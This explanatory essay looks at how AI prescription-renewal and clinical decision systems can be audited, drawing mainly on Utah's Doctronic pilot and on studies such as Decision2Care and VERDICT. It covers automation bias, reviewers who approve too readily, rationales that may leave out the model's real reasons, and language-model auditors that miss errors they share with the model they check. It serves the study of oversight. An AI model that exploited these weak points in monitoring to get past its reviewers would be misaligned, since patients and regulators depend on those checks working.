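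The 91% is how often physicians thought renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. When that information is incomplete, the AI and the physician can make the same mistake. The physicians also knew what the AI had recommended, and experiments on over-trust show that a recommendation can lead clinicians towards a wrong answer.

The true error rate among recommended renewals depends on two unknown numbers:

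$$e=0.91a+0.09d$$

Here *a* is the share of wrong renewals among those the physicians agreed with, and *d* is the share among those they questioned. With a 91% agreement rate, the error rate would be 1.8% if all the renewals they agreed with were right and a fifth of those they questioned were wrong. At the same agreement rate, it would be 6.4% if 5% of the renewals they agreed with were also wrong.

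To estimate *a*, the state would need to check some of the agreed renewals against fuller information, ideally with reviewers who have not seen the system's recommendation.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a page updated about three months into the pilot, reports that Doctronic had rated the risk of each reported disagreement using a published scale. The ratings ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". This is mildly reassuring about the cases where physicians objected, but the ratings don't cover errors that both the AI and the physicians missed.

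The same page reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic has to report any harm it learns about, but it may not learn about much. For example, an emergency department that treats a patient for high potassium has no particular reason to contact the company that renewed her tablets, and she may not connect her high potassium with the tablets either.

Using agreement rates to decide when to reduce review also creates a problem, because reviewers who approve too readily would help the system pass. The Office says that a clinical tool ordinarily has to reach a set agreement rate with its reviewers before it moves to lighter monitoring. Doctronic's agreement includes physician agreement among the benchmarks for phase one but gives no target figure. It refers to Doctronic's "in-house licensed physicians", so the reviewers may well work for the company they are checking. There is no evidence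 that they were too lenient, but an agreement rate could not reveal whether they were.

### Renewing without the chart

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board had learned of the agreement only after the state made it. The letter's main clinical objection was that a renewal requires a fresh decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, made a similar argument in May and added that laboratory tests may be overdue.

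KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that several board members also objected to renewals without a physician seeing the patient, and that the board's chair, Alan Smith, feared nothing would change "until we have some deaths".

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician reviewed every renewal. It also cited limits on which drugs the system could renew and invited the board to examine the data as it came in.

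The AI system was not prescribing unsupervised in phase one, so the state's argument is strongest against that fear. The argument is weaker against the board's clinical objection, because a physician who cannot see the latest blood tests cannot fully reassess the patient. It also stops applying in phase two, when the prescription goes out before a physician reviews it.

Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addressed the question of missing information. It compares the pharmacy records Doctronic uses with a full electronic chart, which can contain test results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital letters. The office accepts that this information matters most in long-term treatment, the kind the pilot covers.

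Even so, the Office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their charts, or have a free telehealth appointment, without requiring either. Patients who declined would give a reason. It had three main arguments:

- About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. A strict rule would probably exclude many of the people the pilot could help most.
- Ordinary care often falls short of a full chart review too. Covering doctors approve renewals from a queue, telehealth companies renew for patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill from pharmacy records alone.
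- The pilot's list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so the chart would add only modest protection.

The first argument is serious because patients who run out of tablets can also come to harm. The second shows that the old system has gaps, but the memo itself points out that a pharmacist or emergency doctor can speak to the patient in person, which partly makes up for those gaps.

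The third does not fit the list very well. Besides lisinopril, the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memo says kidney results matter. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) notes that levothyroxine and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug, also require blood tests for safe use. The memo even proposes a recent blood test before the first refill of chlorthalidone, another blood-pressure drug on the list.

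The Office also proposed tighter rules for other drugs. Before each refill, patients taking certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding, warning signs of a bleed in the brain, newly started drugs that interact, and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the request to a physician. A physician would also see the patient after about 90 days and reassess their kidney function. The state has since removed butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list.

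According to a critique in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Doctronic's questions could sometimes make up for a missing chart. The system asks about recent medical events, so the lisinopril patient might mention her visit to the emergency department, and the system should then escalate. But she might forget, or not know that her potassium had been high.

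### The data to September

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained figures that Doctronic had reported to the state, and KUER published them on 22 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, about a quarter.

That seems inconsistent with the 72% the system recommended for renewal in the first five months. The two figures may measure different things, since some requests probably ended early because the patient gave up, failed an identity check or wanted a drug that was not on the list. If the system recommended renewal in 72% of the cases it fully assessed, 600 completed renewals would imply about 830 full assessments, leaving almost 1,500 requests that were not fully assessed. This is only a guess, and the published figures are not enough to confirm it or rule it out.

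The small number also limits how far the pilot can have advanced. The agreement sorts its medicines into at least nine classes. If these are the groups that need 250 renewals each, and only renewals completed by the AI count, at most two could have reached 250 by September.

The five-month results are also a poor guide to a busy service, because the 2,317 requests amount to fewer than nine a day. Reviewers can read each case carefully at that pace, but may not be able to at 240 a day.

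Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. There are now several agreement figures for its system, and they measure different things.

| Agreement | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 99.2% | Treatment plans of the AI and clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits |
| 97% | The company's claim for the pilot; how it counts agreement is unclear |
| 91% | Physicians' views of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months |
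| 85% | Physicians' views of both renewals and escalations in the same period |

The 99.2% figure comes from a study whose authors include Doctronic's two founders, and the study did not test prescription renewals. In the same study, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of visits. Different diagnoses can lead to the same treatment, but the gap also suggests that the study used a fairly generous definition of matching plans.

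The 97% could fit the state's figures if agreement improved after the first five months, or if the company did not count requests for more information as disagreements.

The October data also include 13 renewals with safety concerns in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. If the AI completed all 13, they made up at least 2% of the fewer than 600 renewals it completed. The count would not include renewals that worried only one physician or errors that neither could see.

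In June, the state told Reason that it was exploring the use of outside auditors (*Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment*, 2026). In the autumn it was still checking the company's results, with ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor. Independent clinicians are an improvement on company reviewers, but what they can find depends on whether they see the patients' charts.

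Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and any extension requires a decision by the Office. In mid-November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available.

### Other supervised services

Utah has since expanded the experiment. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes new pilots for acne care and postpartum physical therapy as well as prescriptions. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

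Two of the other companies, Legion Health and August AI, handle renewals under rules similar to Doctronic's, with physicians approving each renewal at first. Legion's service covers medicines for less severe mental health conditions.

Reviewers have more to judge in the acne pilot, where Nolla Health's system can diagnose mild acne and recommend a cream from an approved list. A physician who reviews a renewal knows that another clinician once examined the patient and chose the drug. With a new diagnosis, there is no earlier decision to rely on, so the reviewer has to judge whether the photographs or answers are good enough to rule out other conditions. The state limits the risk by restricting the pilot to one mild condition and a short list of treatments.

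Google has tested a different division of work with AMIE, its experimental system for medical conversations. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), AMIE interviewed patient actors by text but was not allowed to give them individual medical advice. It then sent a physician a summary, possible diagnoses, a treatment plan and a draft message to the patient. The physician could edit these before the patient received anything.

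For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and a separate group of physicians did the interviews under the same restriction. Across 60 scenarios, AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans than these clinicians, and the final decisions after a physician's review were also better. The researchers caution that the set-up differed from normal practice and probably understated what the clinicians could do.

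This study has an advantage over the Utah figures because the researchers wrote the cases and could judge the quality of decisions directly, without treating a physician's agreement as proof that a decision was right. But the final decisions may have been better mostly because AMIE's drafts were better. Measuring the reviewers' contribution would require counting how many of AMIE's wrong proposals the physicians corrected and how many good ones they made worse.

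The actors' scripts also contained everything there was to know about each patient. A physician reviewing real cases would face the same problem as in Utah, because an interview cannot reveal a test result the patient doesn't know about.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules on logs and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. The Act names emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. Software that recommends treatment will usually qualify too, because EU law on medical devices generally requires an outside body to assess such software before sale.

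These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists by name, including emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A high-risk system will have to log events automatically throughout its working life. The logs should help people identify risks, monitor the system after it goes on sale and notice substantial changes to it. The supplier and the clinic using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

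The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. It does not specifically require a medical system to store a rationale or a confidence score. A log of the inputs, output, version and time might well satisfy the Act. An auditor could use that log to check a renewal, but could not see what reason the model gave.

Six months is also short for some prescriptions. If a patient receives two 90-day supplies and becomes ill near the end of the second, the log of the first renewal may be about to expire. Clinics normally have to keep medical records for longer, but a log held by the software company may not be part of those records.

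The Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system's design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, and clinics must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Training may not be enough, since the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan still did worse when the advice contained errors. The Act doesn't set a number of decisions to review or a minimum time for each one, and it doesn't generally require review before a decision takes effect. If a clinic gave a qualified doctor an override button and 240 renewals to review a day, regulators and courts would have to decide whether that was enough support.

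Patients have a separate right to an explanation, which could make the rationale more important. If a clinic uses a high-risk system from the Act's named list to make a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right could apply to emergency triage, but it does not automatically cover every medical device. The Act also does not specify how a clinic should show that a rationale written by a language model is faithful.

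### What the FDA asks

In the United States, the rules depend largely on whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats the software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that makes recommendations to health professionals from being treated as a device. Among other conditions, the software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

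The FDA's guidance on this exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (revised in January 2026), describes what a professional needs for such a review. The developer should explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it requires, how it works and how well it did in testing. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out missing or unusual data.

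For lisinopril, that could mean showing the potassium result with its date and a warning that the result is too old. A physician could check the date against the protocol whether or not the rationale is faithful.

The guidance covers what the professional can see when making the decision. It does not require a confidence score, or require a clinic to store the explanation for a later audit. The exemption also depends on what the developer intends the software to do. Even if a product is designed for careful review, clinicians could still approve each recommendation within seconds.

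Urgent decisions are harder to fit into the exemption because a clinician may have no time to examine the reasons. The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so a chatbot that tells a patient with chest pain to wait for a routine appointment would fall outside it.

Doctronic's system seems to fit the exemption poorly after phase one, because in phases two and three a prescription goes to the pharmacy before any physician has reviewed the basis for it. But the FDA does not automatically act against software outside the exemption. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the agency declined to comment at the launch and described the matter as outside its remit. By July, the FDA had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

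For now, Doctronic's contract with Utah sets most of the detailed rules on what the company must log and how many renewals physicians must review. The company has also held talks with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri. Each state could ask for more than Utah did, such as a dated list of the information behind each renewal, the model version, and a record of what the reviewer opened.

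## Checks that do not depend on believing the record

Utah's physicians could not have caught an error that didn't show in the information Doctronic's system gave them. They also knew what the system had recommended. A clinic can test a decision in other ways, such as running the model again with one fact changed, checking each claim against the chart, asking someone to decide without seeing the model's answer, or finding out what happened to the patient.

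### A probability for every option

*Re-run tests* repeat a decision with one input removed or changed. Researchers have mostly tried them on exam questions, where an unchanged answer proves little because several findings may each have been enough to support it. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* uses them on hospital records, with a system designed to run them quickly.

The Decision2Care system diagnoses emergency patients and recommends treatment without writing a rationale. Its *decision model* reads the patient's information and gives a probability for each option in a list, such as possible diagnoses, or the probability that a statement is true, such as "this patient needs a lipase test now".

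An ordinary program, the *controller*, turns these probabilities into actions by fixed rules. It carries out the most probable action on a list and orders a blood test if the probability reaches 0.5. It then adds the result to the patient's information and asks the model the next question. At each step it saves the question, the information the model had, the probabilities and the rule. An auditor can trace any action to the probabilities behind it, or return to a saved step and ask the model a new question.

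One patient with appendicitis had a recorded allergy to cefaclor, an antibiotic. Decision2Care first chose metronidazole with ceftriaxone, a relative of cefaclor, and its allergy check flagged the ceftriaxone. The check then flagged the replacement, cefazolin, and passed metronidazole with ciprofloxacin. A written rationale might have described only the final combination.

Another patient had pain in the upper right abdomen soon after surgeons removed the gallbladder. The cause was a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lungs, which doctors often miss. The researchers went back through the saved steps and asked the model for the probability of each disease. From the history alone, it gave 0.89 to cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder, even though the patient's gallbladder had been removed. It gave pulmonary embolism 0.05, which rose to 0.45 after a CT scan of the abdomen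 and 0.96 after a CT scan of the chest.

An auditor can see from these numbers that the chest scan settled the diagnosis, but not why the model's first guess was so strange. The history gave cholecystitis as the reason for the operation, which may have misled the model. An auditor could test that by deleting the phrase and asking the model again.

### Results on 546 past admissions

Decision2Care averaged 86.5% accuracy over five runs on 546 past emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. MIRA-v2, a text-based system, scored between 86.1% and 91.7%, depending on the language model it used. Decision2Care took about 2 seconds per patient, and MIRA-v2 took more than 90.

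To find out which evidence the diagnoses rested on, the researchers removed one source at a time and repeated the diagnosis.

| Information removed | Admissions that had it | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CT reports | 303 | 24.4 points |
| Ultrasound reports | 146 | 16.4 points |
| Lipase and amylase (blood tests for pancreatitis) | 152 | 9.9 points |

Removing routine blood tests, examination findings or vital signs changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points. Among the 37 patients with pancreatitis who had lipase and amylase results, removing those results cut accuracy by 54.1 points, and removing any other source made no difference. Doctors diagnose pancreatitis with these two tests, so the model was evidently using the right evidence.

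Random variation was also small. When the researchers repeated treatment questions unchanged, 73 of 3,875 positive decisions (1.9%) fell below the threshold. Removals are easier to interpret here than in the exam-question studies, where the models were less consistent.

After each diagnosis, the model also gave the probability that it was right. In one run of 546 admissions, 269 (49.3%) scored at least 0.70, and 265 of those diagnoses (98.5%) were right. The run had 71 errors, slightly fewer than the about 74 implied by the average accuracy of 86.5%. Only 4 were among the confident cases. The other 67 were among the 277 less confident cases, so a clinician who reviewed those would have found nearly one in four wrong.

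The 98.5% accuracy depends heavily on one disease. Appendicitis accounted for 130 of the 269 confident cases, and Decision2Care got all 130 right. It got 4 of the other 139 wrong, or about 3%. A hospital with a different mix of patients would have to measure its own rate, and the paper recommends checking the cut-off and the calibration on local patients.

### Tracing the four confident errors

The researchers then looked for the step at which each confident error arose.

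| Hospital's recorded diagnosis | Decision2Care's diagnosis | Diagnosis without the imaging report |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatitis caused by gallstones | Cholecystitis | Still wrong |
| Cholecystitis | Gallstones without cholecystitis | Right |
| Cholecystitis | Blocked bile duct | Right |
| Cholecystitis | Bleeding into the abdomen | Right |

In all four, confidence jumped from 0.23–0.47 to 0.72–0.85 when a single imaging report arrived. In the pancreatitis case, an ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the model gave that as its diagnosis. It had never ordered lipase or amylase. When the researchers added the patient's lipase result, the diagnosis stayed wrong but the confidence fell to 0.62, low enough to send the case to a clinician.

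The last case is arguably not a mistake. The scan was from the day after surgeons removed the gallbladder, and it did show bleeding, but the hospital had recorded the disease that led to the operation.

An auditor would have a harder job than the researchers, who already knew the recorded diagnoses. If removing a report changes the answer, the auditor learns that the decision depended on the report and should read it closely, but does not learn which answer is right. CT reports usually helped, as the 24.4-point fall shows, so a change after removing one would more often be for the worse.

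The design has other limits:

- Decision2Care can choose only from the options it has. It cannot invent a test, but someone has to think of the right option in advance.
- All the tests used old records, so the system could see only results that doctors had obtained at the time. When it asked for a CT scan, the record contained a report 72% of the time.
- Nobody has yet tested whether clinicians at work catch more errors with these records. The model answered an average of 233 questions per patient, far more than anyone could read for a routine renewal.

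### Re-running the lisinopril renewal

A clinic can use the method without the special design. An auditor who suspected that the remark about Dr. Osei affected the decision would need only about five runs with the remark and five without it. If the remark had no effect and the ten runs produced five renewals and five escalations, the chance that all the renewals would fall in one group and all the escalations in the other would be less than 1 in 100.

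The auditor could also add the hospital's letter to the inputs and rerun the model. If the model then escalates, the clinic should repair its chart search. If it still renews despite a potassium of 5.9, better searching will not help, and the clinic needs a different model or different instructions.

One MIRA-v2 diagnosis with Claude Sonnet 5 cost about 15 cents and took 100 seconds, so ten re-runs would cost about $1.50 and take about 17 minutes. A renewal should need less work than a full diagnosis. The clinic needs the exact inputs, and the company has to keep offering the same model version. The main limitation is that an auditor has to suspect something before removing it. Few auditors would think to delete a remark about a doctor unless they had seen one cause trouble before.

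### Claims that link to the chart

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* instead describes a system, VERDICT, that builds its rationale from the facts that determine the decision. VERDICT decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. A language model breaks the trial's requirements into separate conditions and looks for each one in the patient's record. It labels a condition *observed* if the record settles it, *imputed* if the record doesn't mention it but a written policy supplies a default, and *unresolved* otherwise.

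A logic program then works out the decision. It also lists the assumptions and the smallest set of changes that would reverse the result. Finally, a language model puts all this into ordinary prose.

An invented version for the lisinopril renewal might look like this:

| Condition | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium is normal | Observed: yes, 4.4 mmol/L | Blood test, 14 months ago |
| Blood test within 12 months | Observed: no | Same test |
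| No emergency visit since that test | Imputed: none | Nothing in the retrieved chart |

The second row would stop the renewal, since the logic program applies the protocol the same way every time. Language models are less dependable. In the paper's tests, models given the rules for missing information in their instructions made the required decision in only 65% to 68% of cases, and in no more than 81% even with much more help.

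The third row is wrong, but it is still useful because it shows the gap that the original rationale hid, so a reviewer knows to phone the patient or search for hospital letters. Many errors seem to come from such gaps. Of the 59 disagreements between VERDICT and a set of human judgments that researchers examined, 31 came from how VERDICT had filled in missing information and only 10 from misreading the text.

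A reviewer can use a link to the chart to confirm that an entry exists and has the stated value and date. The link does not show that the entry is correct, that it supports the conclusion, or that there is no newer entry elsewhere. For example, a link to the 14-month-old potassium result would have been accurate despite the result's age.

One clinician compared VERDICT's rationales with those of two other systems, without knowing which system had written each one. In the comparison with ZSPM, an earlier published system, the clinician preferred VERDICT's rationales in 13 of 16 cases and called the other three ties. In the comparison with a matcher that simply asks a language model, the clinician preferred VERDICT's rationales in 11 cases and the matcher's in 3, and called 2 ties.

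The researchers picked the cases so that VERDICT disagreed with the reference answer in half of them. In the ZSPM comparison, the clinician nevertheless gave VERDICT's rationales an average of 5.00 out of 5 for how well they traced to the chart and 4.94 for how well they supported the decision. The clinician never preferred ZSPM, even in the four cases where only ZSPM matched the reference. Some reference answers may have been wrong, and 16 cases is very few, but the result suggests that a well-organised, well-linked rationale can satisfy a clinician about equally whether the decision is right or wrong. The researchers warn that such rationales may look authoritative when the language model has misread the chart.

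The paper also tests whether the stated reasons are the real ones. When a language model rejected a patient, the researchers had another model edit the patient's record so that none of the stated reasons applied, then asked the first model again. If the list of reasons was complete, the rejection should have become an acceptance. It did in 65.0% of cases for the best of the ordinary systems and 26.6% for the worst. A clinician checked a sample of the edits and found about 80% valid. Even if all the faulty edits were among the failures, excluding them would raise the best result only to about 81%.

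This version of the re-run test changes all the stated reasons at once, so it works even when each reason alone would be sufficient. In the earlier example of swollen lips and an old blood test, the auditor would correct both, and if the model still escalated, there must have been a reason it did not state. VERDICT should always pass this test as long as the language model has read the record correctly, because its logic program finds the reasons by working out what would reverse the decision.

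### A second reviewer who has not seen the answer

In a *blinded second review*, another clinician makes the decision without seeing the model's output, its rationale, its score or the first reviewer's verdict. This catches errors that the first reviewer approved because the model had recommended them. It could also measure how many of the Utah renewals that physicians agreed with were wrong, a number missing from the results.

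Suppose a clinic takes 200 approved renewals at random and gives a second clinician the full charts. The second clinician would have refused 14 of them. Two clinicians can reasonably differ, so a third reviews those 14 and finds 5 real errors. The error rate among approved renewals is then about 2.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8% to 5.7%. At four minutes per chart, the review takes more than 13 hours.

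*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* includes a similar check on another task. Three intensive care clinicians each predicted whether 72 patients would survive, before seeing the system's prediction. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the system was wrong about survival to 90 days in 33 of them. In 20 of those 33, at least two of the three clinicians made the same mistake, so a majority vote would have challenged only 13 of the wrong predictions.

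Checking whether a blood test is out of date is much easier than predicting death, so reviewers of renewals should do better. But people who work from the same facts often make the same mistakes, and blinding doesn't make that less likely.

The clinicians then saw the system's predictions and rated them at least defensible in 182 of 216 reviews. Of the 216 reviews, 99 concerned predictions that turned out wrong. Even if all 34 unfavourable ratings were among those 99, the clinicians rated the prediction at least defensible in the other 65. This is not necessarily over-trust, since a sensible prediction can turn out wrong and clinicians could choose the rating "defensible, I would differ".

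The clinicians took a median of 3.4 minutes to make their own prediction and 1.2 minutes to review the system's. They already knew the patient when they began the review, so someone new to the case would take longer than 1.2 minutes.

### Planting errors to measure reviewers

A clinic can also test its reviewers directly. It takes a sound prescription renewal from the past, introduces a mistake, and puts it in the queue with the real ones. It then counts how many of these planted errors the reviewers catch. The clinic needs a reliable block so that the fake renewals can never reach a pharmacy.

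The catch rate can correct the estimate of how many errors the model makes. In the earlier example of 1,000 renewals, reviewers who caught 60% of errors led the clinic to an estimate of 30 when the true number was 50. Dividing by the catch rate repairs this:

$$\hat E_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{\hat E}{s}=\frac{30}{0.6}=50$$

Here $\hat E$ is the estimate from the reviews and *s* is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. A clinic needs many planted errors to estimate *s* precisely. The table does not account for chance error in the 30.

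| Errors planted | Caught | 95% confidence interval for the catch rate | Corrected estimate per 1,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 36–81% | 37–83 |
| 100 | 60 | 50–70% | 43–60 |

Reviewing 100 planted errors at four minutes each takes nearly seven hours. This time does not directly help any patient, but the planted errors may keep reviewers alert.

The type of planted error matters as much as the number of errors. In some fake lisinopril cases, the clinic could put an out-of-date blood test in the stored inputs, and in others it could put a hospital letter deep in the full chart. If reviewers catch 80% of the old tests and 5% of the letters, they are reading the record but not opening the chart.

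This method covers only mistakes that somebody thought to plant. For example, no one would have planted a missed scan before learning that the search misses scans. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the fakes, especially if the edits leave small inconsistencies, which would make the measured catch rate too high.

### Finding out what happened to the patients

Of these checks, only outcome follow-up can reveal an error that nobody could have seen in the chart. The clinic looks for later hospital visits, abnormal blood tests or deaths, then works back to the decision.

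Counting cases of serious harm works poorly as a check because most wrong renewals cause none and most harm has other causes. Suppose a clinic makes 5,000 renewals a month and 5% are wrong. Within three months, 2% of the patients with wrong renewals need hospital treatment, compared with 0.5% of the others. About 29 of each month's patients would need hospital treatment, and only 5 of them would have had wrong renewals. If the model's error rate doubled, the total would rise by about 4. Chance commonly moves a count of this size by 5 or so, so the clinic would probably not notice the increase.

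A narrower outcome, such as the next potassium result, is more useful. The clinic could look up that result for everyone whose lisinopril it renewed, and open the chart whenever the result is high. A high result would give the clinic a reason to look for the hospital's letter. That would be months late for this patient, but perhaps in time to fix the search for others. The check would miss patients who are never tested again or whose results the clinic cannot see.

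Someone still has to judge whether the decision was at fault, because a patient's potassium can rise after a sound prescription renewal, and a wrong renewal can turn out to do no harm.

### Language models as auditors

All of these checks take clinicians' time, which having another language model read the records could reduce. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used language models to judge medical text. In the 13 studies it compared on simple agreement, the model agreed with human experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%.

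Simple agreement flatters an auditor when most records are sound. If 95% of decisions are right, an auditor that passes everything agrees with an expert 95% of the time and catches nothing. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

In this formula, $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The auditor that passes everything gets a kappa of 0, and a perfect one gets 1. Across ten studies, Li and colleagues found kappas from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. In one study, the model agreed with experts 80% of the time but had a kappa of 0.59.

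A result for Claude Opus 4.6 is more worrying for anyone planning an audit. Its kappa for checking medical concepts fell from 0.78 on the originals to 0.24 on versions that researchers had altered. This matters because an auditor's job is to notice when something is wrong.

Measured agreement also depends on the choice of expert. In another study, the model agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. The review also describes models that gave credit for fluent writing, tidy organisation and a confident tone when the content was wrong. A polished rationale could therefore mislead the automatic auditor for the same reason that it misleads a person.

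In *CareTransition-Audit*, Dasula, Desikan and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to auditing a record. They wrote 46 questions about what a hospital discharge summary should contain, such as allergies, changes to medicines and plans for follow-up. One clinician and 11 language models answered the questions for 50 summaries, choosing "yes", "no" or "unclear", or "not applicable" for some questions.

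Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest kappa, 0.496. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy, 81.4%, but an auditor that answered "yes" to everything would have been nearly as accurate, because the clinician found an average of 79.0% of the items present.

A clinic might instead use the model only to pick out the worst records for a person to read. Gemini did best at ranking the summaries by completeness, with a rank correlation with the clinician of 0.537 (95% confidence interval 0.321 to 0.706), where 1 would be the same order. That is better than picking at random, but many of the summaries the clinician found least complete would not have been among those Gemini ranked lowest.

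The models did worst on the items where a person's attention would have been most useful. The clinician marked 38 items as unclear, often because the summary contained only part of the information. Gemini answered "yes" to 20 of them and "no" to 17, and Claude answered "yes" to 15 and "no" to 20, so neither gave much sign that those items needed a second look. But all 11 models rated the summaries as less complete than the clinician did, so as auditors they would probably report false gaps more often than they would miss real ones. Dasula and colleagues used summaries from one hospital and labels from one clinician, and they did not test records of a model's decisions.

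Language models do better with a narrow question. In the Decision2Care study, Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether each diagnosis matched the recorded one, and it agreed with a fixed matching rule on all 546 diagnoses. For lisinopril, an ordinary program can check whether the blood test is less than 12 months old by comparing two dates. A language model is more useful for free text, such as a hospital letter that mentions high potassium.

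### When the auditor makes the same mistake

An auditor helps only with errors that it does not share. Li and colleagues describe the risk when the auditor and the model it checks come from the same family. The two models have probably learned from similar text and have similar gaps, so a GPT model may approve another GPT model's error because neither can detect it.

In one of the two sets of cases in VERDICT's evaluation, a panel of five GPT-5 judges supplied the reference answers, and the systems being tested ran on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. This is a weakness because any mistake the judges shared with those systems would have counted as a right answer. The researchers had a clinician check a sample, and they used human judgments for the other set.

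Suppose a renewal model makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, and an auditing model catches 80% of planted errors. If the auditor did equally well on real errors, it would miss 10. But if 20 of the 50 are mistakes the auditor would also make, it would miss all 20, plus a fifth of the other 30, for a total of 26. A test with planted errors would not reveal this, because people invent those errors. To measure the overlap, the clinic has to test the auditor on real errors found independently, through blinded chart reviews or patient outcomes.

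An auditing model from a different company should share fewer of the first model's tendencies, but it would still lack the missing letter if it read only the stored inputs. In the lisinopril case, the clinic would do better to give the auditor the whole chart, including scanned pages, and ask it to find any potassium result newer than the one in the record.
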